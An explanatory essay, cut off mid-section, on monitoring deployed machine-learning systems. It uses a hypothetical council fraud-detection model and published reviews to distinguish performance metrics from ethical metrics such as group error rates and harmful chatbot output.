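# Performance metrics and ethical metrics in the monitoring of deployed machine-learning systems

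## What is watched once a machine-learning system is in use

Production monitoring means continually collecting and analysing data from a machine-learning system in use to judge whether it works as it should. Organisations that run such systems have long tracked performance metrics, which measure how well a system achieves the goal its operator has set, such as how often its predictions are right, how quickly it responds and how many requests fail. Many now also track ethical metrics, which they use as evidence of whether the system treats people as it should, whatever the operator's goal. Examples include the gap in error rates between men and women and the number of harmful answers a chatbot gives. Both kinds of metric often appear on the same dashboard and are calculated in the same way, so people may be inclined to interpret them alike.

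### The system around the model

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose parameters come from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It is useful only as part of a larger system. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of academic and trade literature, calls this larger system a "production ML system". It includes the data sources, the code that turns them into inputs, the servers, the application that uses the predictions, and the people who run the system and act on its output.

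In a hypothetical case, a city council uses a model to select benefit claims for fraud investigation. The system receives records from the tax and housing registers, and code turns them into inputs such as income and household size. The model scores each claim, an application puts the highest-scoring claims in a queue, and an investigator opens the files.

The council's system can fail while every part of it is running, whereas ordinary software tends to fail visibly, with a page that will not load or an error in a log. Suppose the tax office starts sending monthly income instead of yearly income. The field still holds a valid number and the model still returns a score in a fraction of a second, but every claimant now appears to earn a twelfth of what they did before. A monitor that tracks only uptime and response time would show no problem.

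*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) recounts a real case in which Air Canada's customer-service chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively. No such policy existed, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. The answer was fluent and arrived normally, and no component compared it with the airline's rules. Bajaj also cites a study of AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five measurement periods while the variety of the outputs shrank by a factor of 6.5. The paper's headline figure, that 53% of 36 public incidents were silent in this way, deserves less weight because the sample is small and Bajaj counts the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software as an AI system.

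Naveed, Grundy and colleagues surveyed 91 practitioners for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) and found that 70% had met problems in running systems, most often with the quality of the model's output. Those problems suggest a need for monitoring, but an earlier survey, *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), found that just under 40% of production models were monitored.

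### From a number to an action

A metric is a number computed from data about the system by a fixed rule. It becomes an indicator when an organisation tracks it over time and uses it to guide decisions. A threshold is the value of an indicator at which someone must act.

Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. At the council, engineers might define the metric as the share of investigated claims that turn out to be fraudulent, with a threshold of 60%. The system then logs every score and every investigator's verdict. A weekly job computes the share as 48% and sends an alert. Someone reads the logs, discovers the change in the income field, and repairs the data feed or goes back to an earlier version. In the literature the review covers, software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still choose most of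 the metrics and do most of the investigating.

### Four cells and the fractions they yield

Most measures of quality for a system that gives yes-or-no answers come from one small table, the confusion matrix. Suppose the council handles 1,000 claims in a month, of which 100 are fraudulent, and the model flags 120.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 40 (false positives) | 120 |
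| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 860 (true negatives) | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all claims that the model classifies correctly, here 940 of 1,000 (80 fraudulent and 860 legitimate), or 94%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, here 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of fraudulent claims that the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Accuracy overstates how well a model performs when the condition it is meant to detect is rare. A model that flagged no claims would have 90% accuracy here, but its recall would be zero.

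The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted condition is in fact true, here 10%. Three further fractions describe what happens to the 40 honest claimants under suspicion:

- The false positive rate is, among people the system should not flag, the share it does flag: 40 / 900, or 4.4%.
- The false discovery rate is, among people the system flags, the share it should not have flagged: 40 / 120, or 33%. It always equals one minus precision.
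- The false positive share is, among all members of a group, the share the system wrongly flags: 40 / 1,000, or 4%.

The same 40 people produce all three fractions, so a statement about "false positives" means little without its denominator. Much fairness monitoring consists of computing such fractions for each group and comparing them.

An overall figure can also hide poor performance for a small group. If 50 of the 1,000 claimants belong to a minority and the model gets 20 of them wrong, its accuracy is 60% for that group but still 94% overall. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring research, lists such local failures among the field's common difficulties, since they go unnoticed unless someone breaks the data down.

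### Why the right answer comes late or never

Everything in the table depends on knowing which claims were fraudulent. The actual outcome, against which an operator checks a prediction, is called the ground truth. An exercise supplies it with the numbers, but the operator of a live system may wait months for an investigation to establish it, and a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

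Some predictions are never checked against the true outcome. If a council's model flags 120 of 1,000 claims as fraudulent and the council investigates only those, nobody learns that 20 of the other 880 were also fraudulent. The council can work out the model's precision, but not its recall or accuracy. Acting on a prediction can also remove the evidence needed to check it. A bank that blocks a suspicious payment may never find out whether the payment was genuine. For systems that write text, there is often no single right answer to compare the output with.

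When operators cannot measure something directly, they use a proxy, such as the model's own confidence or a second language model's assessment of the first one's answers. Naveed and colleagues stress that such an assessment is still a substitute for the judgement of users or experts. Fifteen of the sources they reviewed report missing ground truth as a problem, and eight offer a workaround.

### Drift

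The most widely used proxies measure drift, a change over time in the data a system receives or in how those data relate to the outcome. Data drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs X, as when the council starts to receive many more claims from students. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome Y given the inputs, as when frequent changes of address, once associated with fraud, become ordinary because of a housing shortage. Prediction drift is a change in the model's outputs, which an operator can see without knowing any outcomes. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* also separates natural drift, which comes from changes in the world, from unnatural drift, which comes from faults in the data supply, as with the council's monthly incomes.

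To detect data drift, a monitor compares recent inputs with a reference set, usually the training data. One common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. If 40% of incomes in the training data were below £15,000 and 55% of this month's are, the gap at £15,000 is 15 percentage points. The statistic is the largest such gap at any income level, and the monitor raises an alert when the statistic passes a threshold.

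An alert about changed inputs is not a reliable sign that the model has become less accurate, because inputs can change without making the model worse, and a model can go wrong while its inputs look the same. Concept drift bears more directly on whether the model is still right, but tracking it through the model's errors requires ground truth, which is scarce. Two of the 94 sources in the 2026 review monitor concept drift.

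### Where fairness, harm and compliance came in

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 sources, sorts what people monitor into five categories: data, model behaviour, operations, business and responsible ML. The first four are the usual ones. Monitoring system health comes from ordinary software practice, and machine learning added data quality and model quality. Responsible ML covers fairness, safety, privacy and several rarer concerns.

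The 2026 review lists the ethical metrics under the parts of the system where they appear, rather than in a separate category for this fifth family. The arrangement is roughly as follows.

| Family | Usual quantities | Ethical quantities added |
|---|---|---|
| System health | response time, uptime, failed requests, processor load | none |
| Data quality | missing values, wrong formats, drift in inputs | none |
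| Model quality | accuracy, precision, recall, prediction drift | fairness gaps, toxic or policy-breaking output |
| Business results | sales conversion, task success, user experience | harmful impact, compliance, accountability |

The additions have received uneven attention. Of the 136 sources in the 2025 review, 45 were aimed at detecting a loss of model performance and 8 at ensuring fairness. Another 27 were aimed at safe and reliable operation, but this often meant the safety of physical systems, such as a car that must brake in time. In the 2026 review, safety was among the most frequently monitored properties, and the term also covered harmful, adversarial or policy-violating behaviour, much of it in text generators. Fairness still received comparatively little attention, and compliance less.

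### NIST's six categories

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, published another division of the field in March 2026. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, attach a question to each of six categories:

- Functionality: does the system still work as intended?
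- Operational: is its service consistent across the infrastructure?
- Human factors: is it transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality?
- Security: can it withstand attack and misuse?
- Compliance: does it keep to the relevant laws, standards and guidelines?
- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

NIST staff drafted a first set of categories from 23 papers. They also had three language models propose categories from the abstracts, but suggested in the prompt that about six would be enough, so the number of categories means little. Three online workshops followed in April and May 2025, with 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from NIST's AI consortium. (These figures add up to 216, but the report's total is over 250.) At the largest workshop, participants proposed their own categories before seeing and criticising the draft. Two reviewers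 then sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the reading list grew to 87 papers. The categories reflect what specialists discuss, with an emphasis on generative AI, rather than what organisations actually monitor.

Fairness has no category of its own. The closest item is a workshop participant's question, filed under large-scale impacts, about how to tell whether some groups suffer a disproportionate share of adverse events.

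Rao and colleagues report some gaps across all six categories: no trusted standards for methods and tools, little sharing of information about incidents, high costs, and too few qualified staff. Under functionality, participants complained of scarce ground truth, drift that is hard to detect, and a lack of agreed baselines. The human factors category has the longest list of gaps, including a poor understanding of who uses a system and what they want from it. Under compliance, participants said that many organisations do not track violations of their own terms of service. Under large-scale impacts, there are no settled metrics for benefit to people, and incident logs can miss harm that affects thousands of people slightly.

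The specialists mostly knew what they wanted to measure about functionality and asked how to do it, but they were still asking what to measure for compliance.

### How well any of this works

There is little evidence that monitoring catches real problems. The 2026 review covers 94 sources, 37 academic and 57 from gray literature, mainly vendors' websites and preprints. Sixteen report practitioners' experience and have no method to test. Of the other 78, which present an approach or a tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report an offline or controlled evaluation, and 9 report a test in production.

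The mix of sources partly explains this, since 42 of the 45 without an evaluation are gray literature, such as product pages, where one wouldn't expect to find a controlled trial. The lack of a test also doesn't prove that a tool fails. But the reviewers had already excluded methods with no link to practitioners or real deployment, so these 78 should be the closest to real use, and only about one in nine has been tested live. Vendors instead offer evidence of adoption. Coralogix claims more than 4,000 teams as users, and Superwise reports monitoring over 10 billion model outputs. These figures show that people use the tools, but they don't measure how often the tools catch or miss faults.

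Naveed and colleagues distinguish five layers of a production system, from data preparation to the application and its business setting, and none of the sources they reviewed covers the monitoring of all five. The most common complaint, reported by 31 sources, is difficulty in tracing a fault to its cause. Only four sources report gaps in the monitoring of fairness and ethics, while 17 offer ways to fill them. The reviewers suspect that this may reflect how narrowly the field has defined the task rather than how close it is to solving the problem, since most of the proposed solutions deal with fairness and safety and largely leave out other concerns.

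## What makes a metric ethical rather than a performance metric

Reviews of monitoring list ethical metrics by topic (fairness, harmful output, compliance) without explaining what they have in common. A metric's formula and the part of the system it comes from are poor guides to whether it is ethical. Two better guides are whether the metric protects the interests of someone other than the operator and whether a bad reading obliges someone to act, though neither is enough on its own.

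### The same arithmetic for both

Suppose the council is choosing between two models and has tested both on the same 1,000 claimants, 800 in group A and 200 in group B. Each model makes 100 errors.

| | Errors in group A (800 people) | Errors in group B (200 people) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80 (10%) | 20 (10%) | 90% |
| Model 2 | 50 (6.25%) | 50 (25%) | 90% |

Both models have the same accuracy, although Model 2 makes errors four times as often in group B as in group A. The group error rate and overall accuracy come from the same formula, errors divided by cases, applied to different sets of cases, so the formula doesn't make one an ethical metric and the other a performance metric. Subtracting one group's error rate from the other's (25% − 6.25% = 18.75 percentage points) doesn't make the result an ethical metric either. If A and B were machine parts from two production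 lines, an engineer would check a camera after seeing the same gap, and nobody would call it unfair.

Accuracy itself can also be an ethical metric. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, points out that vendors of automated hiring tools advertise their bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let outsiders audit whether the tools predict job performance. One video-interview tool gave the same recording a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf behind the candidate. A tool that scored applicants at random would show no gap between groups in the long run, but every rejected applicant would have grounds to object, and the tool's poor accuracy would be the evidence.

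### Where in the system the number comes from

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems from the Point of View of AI Ethics* (Kemell, Nurminen and Vakkuri, 2024) sorts the metrics of running systems into seven categories: data, model, system and infrastructure, development process, business, users, and field-specific metrics, such as treatment outcomes in medicine. Ethical concerns appear in several categories. The model category includes both fairness and accuracy, the infrastructure category includes both energy use and uptime, and the data category includes both the percentage of data that has been anonymised and completeness.

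They then ask what an operator could monitor under each of the seven requirements in the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. The table summarizes their answers.

| EU requirement | What an operator can monitor | What is mainly a matter of design or organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | signs that a person should step in, such as a widening fairness gap | assessing the effect on fundamental rights before development; letting users make informed choices |
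| Technical robustness and safety | attacks, accuracy, reliability, problems that should trigger a fallback | nothing singled out |
| Privacy and data governance | data quality, access to data | choice of training data, privacy protocols |
| Transparency | current figures for what the system can and cannot do | documentation, telling people that they are dealing with an AI, explainability (checked at deployment) |
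| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | bias in data and outputs, usability for different groups, user feedback | accessible design |
| Societal and environmental well-being | energy use and other environmental effects | effects on society and democracy |
| Accountability | measurements that auditors can use; some negative impacts, with difficulty | trade-offs between aims, redress for people whom the system has harmed |

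Accuracy, a conventional performance metric, is part of an EU requirement for trustworthy AI. Kemell and colleagues similarly note that organisations were looking after security and robustness long before these were called AI ethics. They found rights, informed choice, redress, and effects on society the hardest to monitor, and these are further from ordinary engineering. Under the EU guidelines, operators should monitor social effects carefully, but Kemell and colleagues suspect that suitable metrics will be hard to find.

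The three researchers sorted the metrics conceptually and did not try the sorting out with a company, and some of the entries are debatable. For example, redress is an organisational process, as they say, but the council could still count how many appeals succeed and how long claimants wait for an answer.

### Interests, duties and claims

Metrics are hard to divide into performance metrics that protect the operator's interests and ethical metrics that protect everyone else's, because these interests overlap. The council wants fewer false accusations because each one wastes an investigator's time, and honest claimants want fewer because they are the ones accused. Some interests also deserve no protection, such as a fraudster's interest in a model with low recall.

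The fraudster lacks a claim, a notion that Castro, in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024), takes from the philosopher John Broome. A person has a claim to a good when the reason to give it to them comes from a duty owed to them in particular; needs, rights and debts of gratitude are examples. On this theory, fairness requires that people's claims be satisfied in proportion to their strength, which can conflict with doing the most good. If two patients have equal claims to a single kidney, withholding it from both would treat them equally but waste the kidney, so Broome would hold a lottery. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) likewise argues that the fairness of a distribution depends on people's moral claims to the benefit as well as on what caused the inequality.

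What an operator must do about a bad reading also helps to distinguish the two kinds of metric. An operator whose web shop is slowing down may decide that faster servers aren't worth the money, and this wrongs nobody. An operator whose model causes innocent people to be accused is not free to accept those errors. A contract can also create a duty to act on a performance metric, as when a hosting company promises 99.9% uptime. But the company and its customer can change that duty by agreeing on a different goal, whereas the council cannot cancel what it owes to claimants by revising its own targets.

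People use a number as a performance metric when they use it to judge how well the system serves the operator's goal. They use it as an ethical metric when they use it to judge whether the system respects norms or affected people's claims that may conflict with that goal. One number can have both roles. It has an ethical role if there would still be a reason to act on a bad reading even if the operator no longer had that goal.

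If the council only wants to get as many claims right as possible, it has no reason to prefer Model 1 to Model 2. But a claimant in group B can still ask why people like her should face errors at four times the rate of others. The council may have a good answer, but it can't justify the difference by pointing out that the models have the same overall accuracy.

However, the 25% is only evidence about her claim and does not measure how the system treated her in particular. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), examine an argument by the philosopher Sune Holm that would link group error rates much more closely to the treatment of individuals. Holm argues that when it is impossible to satisfy everyone's claims in proportion to their strength, it is fair to give people with equal claims equal chances, and that equal error rates across groups are fair because they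 do this. Castro and Loi reject the step from rates to chances because many models are deterministic. Once such a model has a claimant's data, her chance of an error is either zero or one, whatever the rate for her group. Castro's alternative is to ask whether her result would have been different had she belonged to the other group. That is a causal question, which a group's error rate cannot answer on its own.

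### Four hard cases

**Response time in emergency dispatch.** Response time is usually a measure of system health, a family for which the earlier table lists no ethical quantities. That seems right for a web shop, but someone having a heart attack has a claim to prompt help, and an average can hide a failure to provide it. Suppose an ambulance service aims for an average of 8 minutes, and help reaches 900 callers in 6 minutes and 100 rural callers in 20. The service meets its goal with an average of 7.4 minutes, but the 100 rural callers have a serious complaint. The average is adequate as a performance metric, but the service needs the times of its slowest responses as an ethical metric.

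**User satisfaction.** Kemell and colleagues class satisfaction as a user metric, a group they describe as closely tied to business, but add that satisfaction surveys may help to give people a say. By default it is a performance metric, because satisfied users come back. The users are also often not the people with the claims. At the council, they are investigators, who may be very satisfied with a tool that makes claimants miserable. Even when the users are the people with the claims, satisfaction can be weak evidence of decent treatment. The Air Canada passenger might have rated the chatbot's answer about bereavement fares highly until the airline refused to pay.

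An operator that tracks electricity use to control its bills is using a performance metric. The metric's ethical role is harder to state in Broome's terms, because the harm from emissions is spread so thinly that it is difficult to name anyone to whom the operator owes a duty over a particular server. That role depends instead on a norm, such as a legal limit or a public commitment to cut emissions. The two roles can conflict. If the operator moves its computing to a region with cheap coal power, its costs fall and its emissions rise, even though its electricity use stays the same.

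**A diagnostic tool's accuracy by group.** *Exploring Bias and Prediction Metrics to Characterise the Fairness of Machine Learning* (2024), a review of health research, describes a model that is good at detecting mental health needs in younger people but wrongly flags many older ones. Its overall accuracy can still look acceptable. A hospital wants correct diagnoses for everyone, so accuracy among older patients usually serves as both a performance metric and an ethical one. The two roles differ when reducing errors for older patients would increase them for others. Suppose a change to the model would correct 10 errors among older patients but cause 15 new ones among younger patients. A hospital that counts only correct diagnoses would reject the change. The older patients would still have a claim to better accuracy, and someone would have to weigh it against the added errors, though it might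 not justify the change.

These cases suggest that the distinction applies better to uses of numbers than to the numbers themselves. This makes it hard to label the columns of a dashboard permanently. It also means that an operator cannot turn an ethical metric into a technical one by relabelling it, because the claim exists whether or not the operator recognises it.

### Can a benchmark measure how ethical a system is?

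If ethical metrics are evidence about claims, one might hope to gather enough of them to rate a system's ethics as a whole. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that this is impossible. Their main target is the use of moral dilemmas to test AI systems. In the Moral Machine experiment, for example, an online game asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and a developer could score a car by how closely its choices match the average answer. Their argument has five premises:

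1. A benchmark consists of a dataset and a metric, and it needs a ground truth with which to compare a system's outputs.
2. For a benchmark of ethics, the ground truth would have to consist of moral facts that people are able to know.
3. Philosophers dispute whether there are any moral facts, so AI researchers may not take them for granted.
4. The data that researchers use instead show what people think is right, which is only a proxy for what is right.
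5. Even if there are moral facts, no dataset can cover all the rare situations that a system will meet in the world.

They conclude that no benchmark can measure how ethical a system is.

Ethical metrics may not need a ground truth, because some tests work without an answer key. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes testing AI agents for the structural conditions of moral competence without using human answers as a baseline. Evaluators can also check whether a system judges a case the same way when only the wording changes. Such tests can show that a system has no stable moral judgement, but they can't show that a consistent system is cruel.

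LaCroix and Luccioni consider an objection to the idea that the ground truth must consist of moral facts. A vision system can learn to tell pictures of unicorns from pictures of horses even though unicorns don't exist, so perhaps a benchmark of ethics doesn't need moral facts either. They reply that the pictures are real and that people agree on what a unicorn looks like. A benchmark of social conventions would be possible in the same way, but it would measure conventions rather than ethics. This seems right, but such a benchmark can still be useful without moral facts. An operator who wants to know whether a chatbot keeps to a stated policy needs only the policy.

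It is hard to deny that philosophers disagree about whether moral facts exist, but their disagreement doesn't show that a benchmark of them is impossible. It would be impossible if there were no moral facts. The disagreement implies only that nobody is entitled to claim that a benchmark measures ethics.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, support the complaint about proxies and also offer an answer to it. They distinguish two tasks: predicting how a population would judge a moral question, and applying a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, to derive a judgement from its principles and the relevant features of the case. A model can do one well and the other badly. They find that most existing benchmarks test agreement with human values, and that some of these are presented as tests of skill in moral reasoning. But they think experts could build a separate ground truth for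 each theory. A test could then establish whether a model applies utilitarianism correctly without anyone having to decide whether utilitarianism is true. Nobody has built such a resource yet, and none of the nine benchmarks they compare meets all their criteria.

Other researchers look at the reasons behind a verdict. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) collects reasons as well as verdicts from people and models, since the two can agree on a verdict for different reasons. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found that language models identify morally relevant facts and weigh moral considerations at least as well as human experts. The University of Alabama at Birmingham reports on a 2026 *Nature* paper, written with Google DeepMind, which argues that current tests fail to prove moral competence and sets out a plan for tests that would. LaCroix and Luccioni could answer that an expert's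 rating is one more human opinion. Reasoning about ethics is also different from treating people well, and the council's fraud model can wrong people even though it does no moral reasoning.

If there are moral facts, the claim of impossibility depends on the premise about rare situations, which looks like the weakest of the five. Tests of driving and diagnosis are informative even though no dataset covers every situation a driver or doctor may meet. LaCroix and Luccioni say that ethics is different because a mistake can do real damage, whereas a chess program can only lose a game. But medicine has high stakes too, and high stakes are a reason to trust a test less, but they don't show that it measures nothing.

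There is still a strong case against any single score for how ethical a system is. Most of it doesn't apply to the group error rates of Model 1 and Model 2, because they require a record of errors and a claim to compare them with, not a ground truth about morality in general. LaCroix and Luccioni similarly recommend that researchers talk about values instead of ethics and specify whose values they mean. In a draft of the same paper, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) offered the template "Model M aligns with the set of values, V, in context, C." This makes reports clearer, but if V is the operator's own list of values, the template describes how well the system serves the operator, and the result is again a performance metric.

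### The values inside accuracy

The distinction between the two kinds of metric may seem to assume that performance metrics are neutral, which they are not. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show exactly what accuracy takes for granted. Let a false positive cost *c* and a false negative cost 1 − *c*. If a model makes FP false positives and FN false negatives in *n* cases, the average cost per case, which they call regret, is

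R = (*c* × FP + (1 − *c*) × FN) / *n*

When *c* is one half, R is half the error rate, so accuracy equals 1 − 2R. The council's original model made 40 false positives and 20 false negatives in 1,000 claims, which gives R = 0.03 and an accuracy of 94%. Ranking models by accuracy therefore treats a false accusation and a missed fraud as equally bad.

Accuracy weights all errors equally, which few people would accept if they saw it written down. Flores and colleagues note that in criminal sentencing this equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. In syphilis testing, according to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), missing a case is 10 to 100 times worse than treating someone unnecessarily. Flores and colleagues had a language model read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and accuracy was still the most common metric at two of them, including FAccT, the main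 conference on fairness in computing. *Making intelligence* argues more broadly that apparently technical choices in benchmark design involve values.

One remedy is to state the weight openly. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) defines weighted accuracy as

WA = (*w* × TP + (1 − *w*) × TN) / (*w* × P + (1 − *w*) × N)

where TP and TN are the true positives and true negatives, P and N are the numbers of people who do and don't have the condition, and *w* is the weight on those who do. With *w* at one half, this is ordinary accuracy. Suppose the council decides that a false accusation is four times as bad as a missed fraud, so that *w* is 0.2, and compares its model with a more cautious one.

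| | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy (*w* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40 | 20 | 94% | 95.1% |
| Cautious model | 10 | 60 | 93% | 97.3% |

Changing the weight reverses the ranking, so the choice of weight is a moral decision with practical results. Anyone who reports plain accuracy, which weights all errors equally, has made that decision by default.

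Accuracy isn't an ethical metric merely because it reflects somebody's values. Every goal does, and a number that measures success by those values is a performance metric in the sense used here. If the council sets *w* by comparing investigators' wages with the money lost to fraud, weighted accuracy measures how well the model serves the budget. If it sets *w* by what honest claimants are owed, the same formula takes on an ethical role as well. Even then, weighted accuracy doesn't take account of who suffers the errors, because the weights depend only on the type of error. If Model 1 and Model 2 each make 100 errors, all false positives, they have the same weighted accuracy for every *w*, even if the errors fall on different people.

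### Ethics as one more software quality

Engineers may object that ethics needs no category of its own, because software has always had qualities beyond its basic function, such as security and reliability, and fairness can join the list. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, partly support this view. They treat five of Australia's eight principles for ethical AI as similar to software qualities: well-being, human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, and reliability and safety. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) takes a similar approach. Its quality model for AI systems (ISO, 2023) includes an entry for reducing societal and ethical risk, and its guidance on evaluating such systems (ISO, 2024) covers that risk alongside effectiveness and user satisfaction.

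Treating fairness as a software quality is a sensible way to do the work. A team can write a fairness requirement, test for it and set an alarm, just as it would for response time. Some software qualities already protect people who don't use the system, as the safety of a car's braking software protects pedestrians. But a property is a "quality" because of how engineers handle it and "ethical" because of why it matters, so a property such as safety can be both.

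The difference between ethical and performance metrics shows when improving one quality worsens another. A buyer who accepts a slower system because it is cheaper bears the delay, whereas an operator that accepts more false accusations to lower its costs makes other people bear the harm. Combining everything into one score makes such trades easy to miss, and the score can depend heavily on how its parts are defined. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) treats fairness and accuracy as utilities to be added up, and applies the method to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. On one definition, its fairness utility was 6.90, compared with 2.18 for a standard measure of accuracy. Oddly, someone who cared only about that kind of fairness would therefore rate COMPAS more highly than someone who cared only about accuracy. A revised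 definition lowered the fairness utility to 1.93.

Some trade-offs are still justified, as with the kidney, where insisting on perfect fairness would help nobody. The people made worse off can reasonably expect an explanation and a way to object. Zhu and colleagues don't include these protections in their list of qualities. They class the other three Australian principles, which are transparency, accountability and contestability (a timely process for challenging a decision), as matters of governance.

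## How an ethical concept becomes a number

Once the council knows which claimants were honest, it can count how many of them its fraud model flagged. It has no comparable record of whom it has treated with respect. People understand respect, dignity and fairness in different ways, so someone has to decide what counts as evidence of them before software can measure them. Social scientists have long had the same problem with concepts such as democracy and ideology. Their approach, measurement theory, helps to show which steps in producing a number involve moral judgements.

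### From "demeaning" to a monthly figure

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapt a framework from the political scientists Adcock and Collier. It has four levels:

- The background concept is the whole range of things people mean by a term.
- The systematised concept is one explicit definition, tied to things that someone can observe.
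- The measurement instrument is the procedure that produces the numbers, such as a classifier or a set of guidelines for human readers.
- The measurement is the resulting number.

Their main example is text that demeans social groups. Suppose the council also runs a chatbot that answers questions about benefits, and wants to track how often its answers demean people. The background concept includes insults, pity, mockery and condescension, aimed at any group. The council has few staff to act on what it finds, so choosing to track this rather than, say, how often the chatbot fails to help people with poor English is already a value choice.

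To define the concept, the council first chooses which groups to consider. Wallach and colleagues give women, people over 40 and people with disabilities as examples. With that list, an answer that demeaned benefit claimants in general would not count, even though claimants are the people who read the answers. The council must then define "demeaning". A phrase such as "threatens people's dignity" is too open to interpretation, so the definition has to name patterns that someone can identify in a sentence.

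Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) list such patterns in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*. They define demeaning text as text that disempowers a group by setting its members apart from other people, often while implying that they are all alike. It can do this in four ways.

| What the text does to the group | Example of a pattern |
|---|---|
| Stigmatises it | calling its members immoral, dangerous or diseased |
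| Others it | describing its members as not really like the rest of us |
| Simplifies it | reducing its members to their bodies, or to a flattering trait such as bravery |
| Dehumanises it | comparing its members to babies, animals or objects |

Including flattering traits is a value choice that many people would dispute. Someone who calls disabled people inspiring may mean it kindly, but some disabled people find it condescending. Collecting more chatbot answers cannot settle whose view the definition should follow.

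The definition also needs a rule for combining the patterns. Wallach and colleagues add up the occurrences, so a comparison to an animal counts the same as condescending praise. A different rule could reverse the ranking of two versions of the chatbot, as with the weights on false accusations and missed frauds.

The council then chooses its instrument, which can be human readers or a language model. The human readers can be experts in language, members of the groups concerned, or crowdworkers, who cost the least. If three people read each answer and the majority decides, two readers who see nothing wrong can overrule an objection from the only disabled reader. A language model could do the reading more cheaply, but whoever writes its instructions faces the same choices.

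Finally, someone applies the instrument to a set of answers. Suppose the chatbot gives 50,000 answers a month, 500 of them about disability, and the only demeaning answers are 50 of those 500. Demeaning answers then make up 0.1% of all answers but 10% of answers about disability. A random sample of 1,000 answers would contain one demeaning answer on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. Both rates are correct, so the council has to decide whether to report the experience of all users or of those who ask about disability.

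### Disputes about the definition and disputes about the instrument

People may object to the council's figure for different reasons. If they think that condescending praise shouldn't count, they disagree with the definition, and Wallach and colleagues call this a conceptual debate. If they have found a bug that leaves one pattern out of the total, they are criticising the instrument, and the debate is operational. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a perfect counter would end the dispute, as it would for the bug but not for the praise.

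Keeping these disputes separate lets more people take part. A claimant can dispute a definition written in plain words, but is unlikely to find the same decision in a classifier's training data. Wallach and colleagues criticise machine-learning researchers for often going straight from a vague idea to a measurement instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, use general definitions of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who helped create them had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

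In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Jacobs and Wallach applied this analysis to fairness. They argue that fairness has several meanings, some of them incompatible, and that many disputes that appear to be about formulas are really about values. Conducting those disputes in mathematical terms makes it harder for the people a system affects to take part.

A formula can also help to expose the values, provided that someone spells out its terms. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, ask anyone who defines unfairness to specify three things: the benefit or harm at stake (*b*), the characteristics that should make no difference to it (*s*), and the factors that can justify a difference (*d*). A system *h* is then fair if, for every *d* and any two groups *s* and *s′*,

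F^h(*b* | *s*, *d*) = F^h(*b* | *s′*, *d*)

where F^h is the distribution of the benefit or harm under that system. In words, people who are alike in the factors that matter have the same prospects, whatever group they belong to.

Suppose the council's fraud model flags people who often change address. If the council counts frequent moves as part of *d*, it can fairly flag those people more often. But if it counts them as part of *s*, because poor tenants have little control over when they move, the same flags are unfair. The equation can be used with either choice, and Truong and colleagues leave that choice to people who know the setting and those the system affects.

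In practice the definition and the instrument influence each other. Wallach and colleagues accept that cost and feasibility will lead people to revise their definitions. The danger is that people will narrow a definition to what software can easily detect. If the council's classifier is bad at spotting condescension, the easiest fix is to drop condescension from the definition, and the figures will improve although the chatbot hasn't changed. A written definition at least leaves a record of the change. It is still unclear whether the framework leads to better metrics, because Wallach and colleagues support it with examples, not a trial.

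### Four kinds of validity

Validity is the degree to which a measurement reflects the concept it is supposed to measure. Reliability is the measurement's consistency. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models to judge other models' output, links validity to systematic errors and reliability to random ones. A judge is unreliable if it scores the same answer differently each time. If it always marks down answers written in a particular dialect, it may be reliable but still invalid.

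Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of validity and treat each as a matter of degree. Four of them matter most for monitoring.

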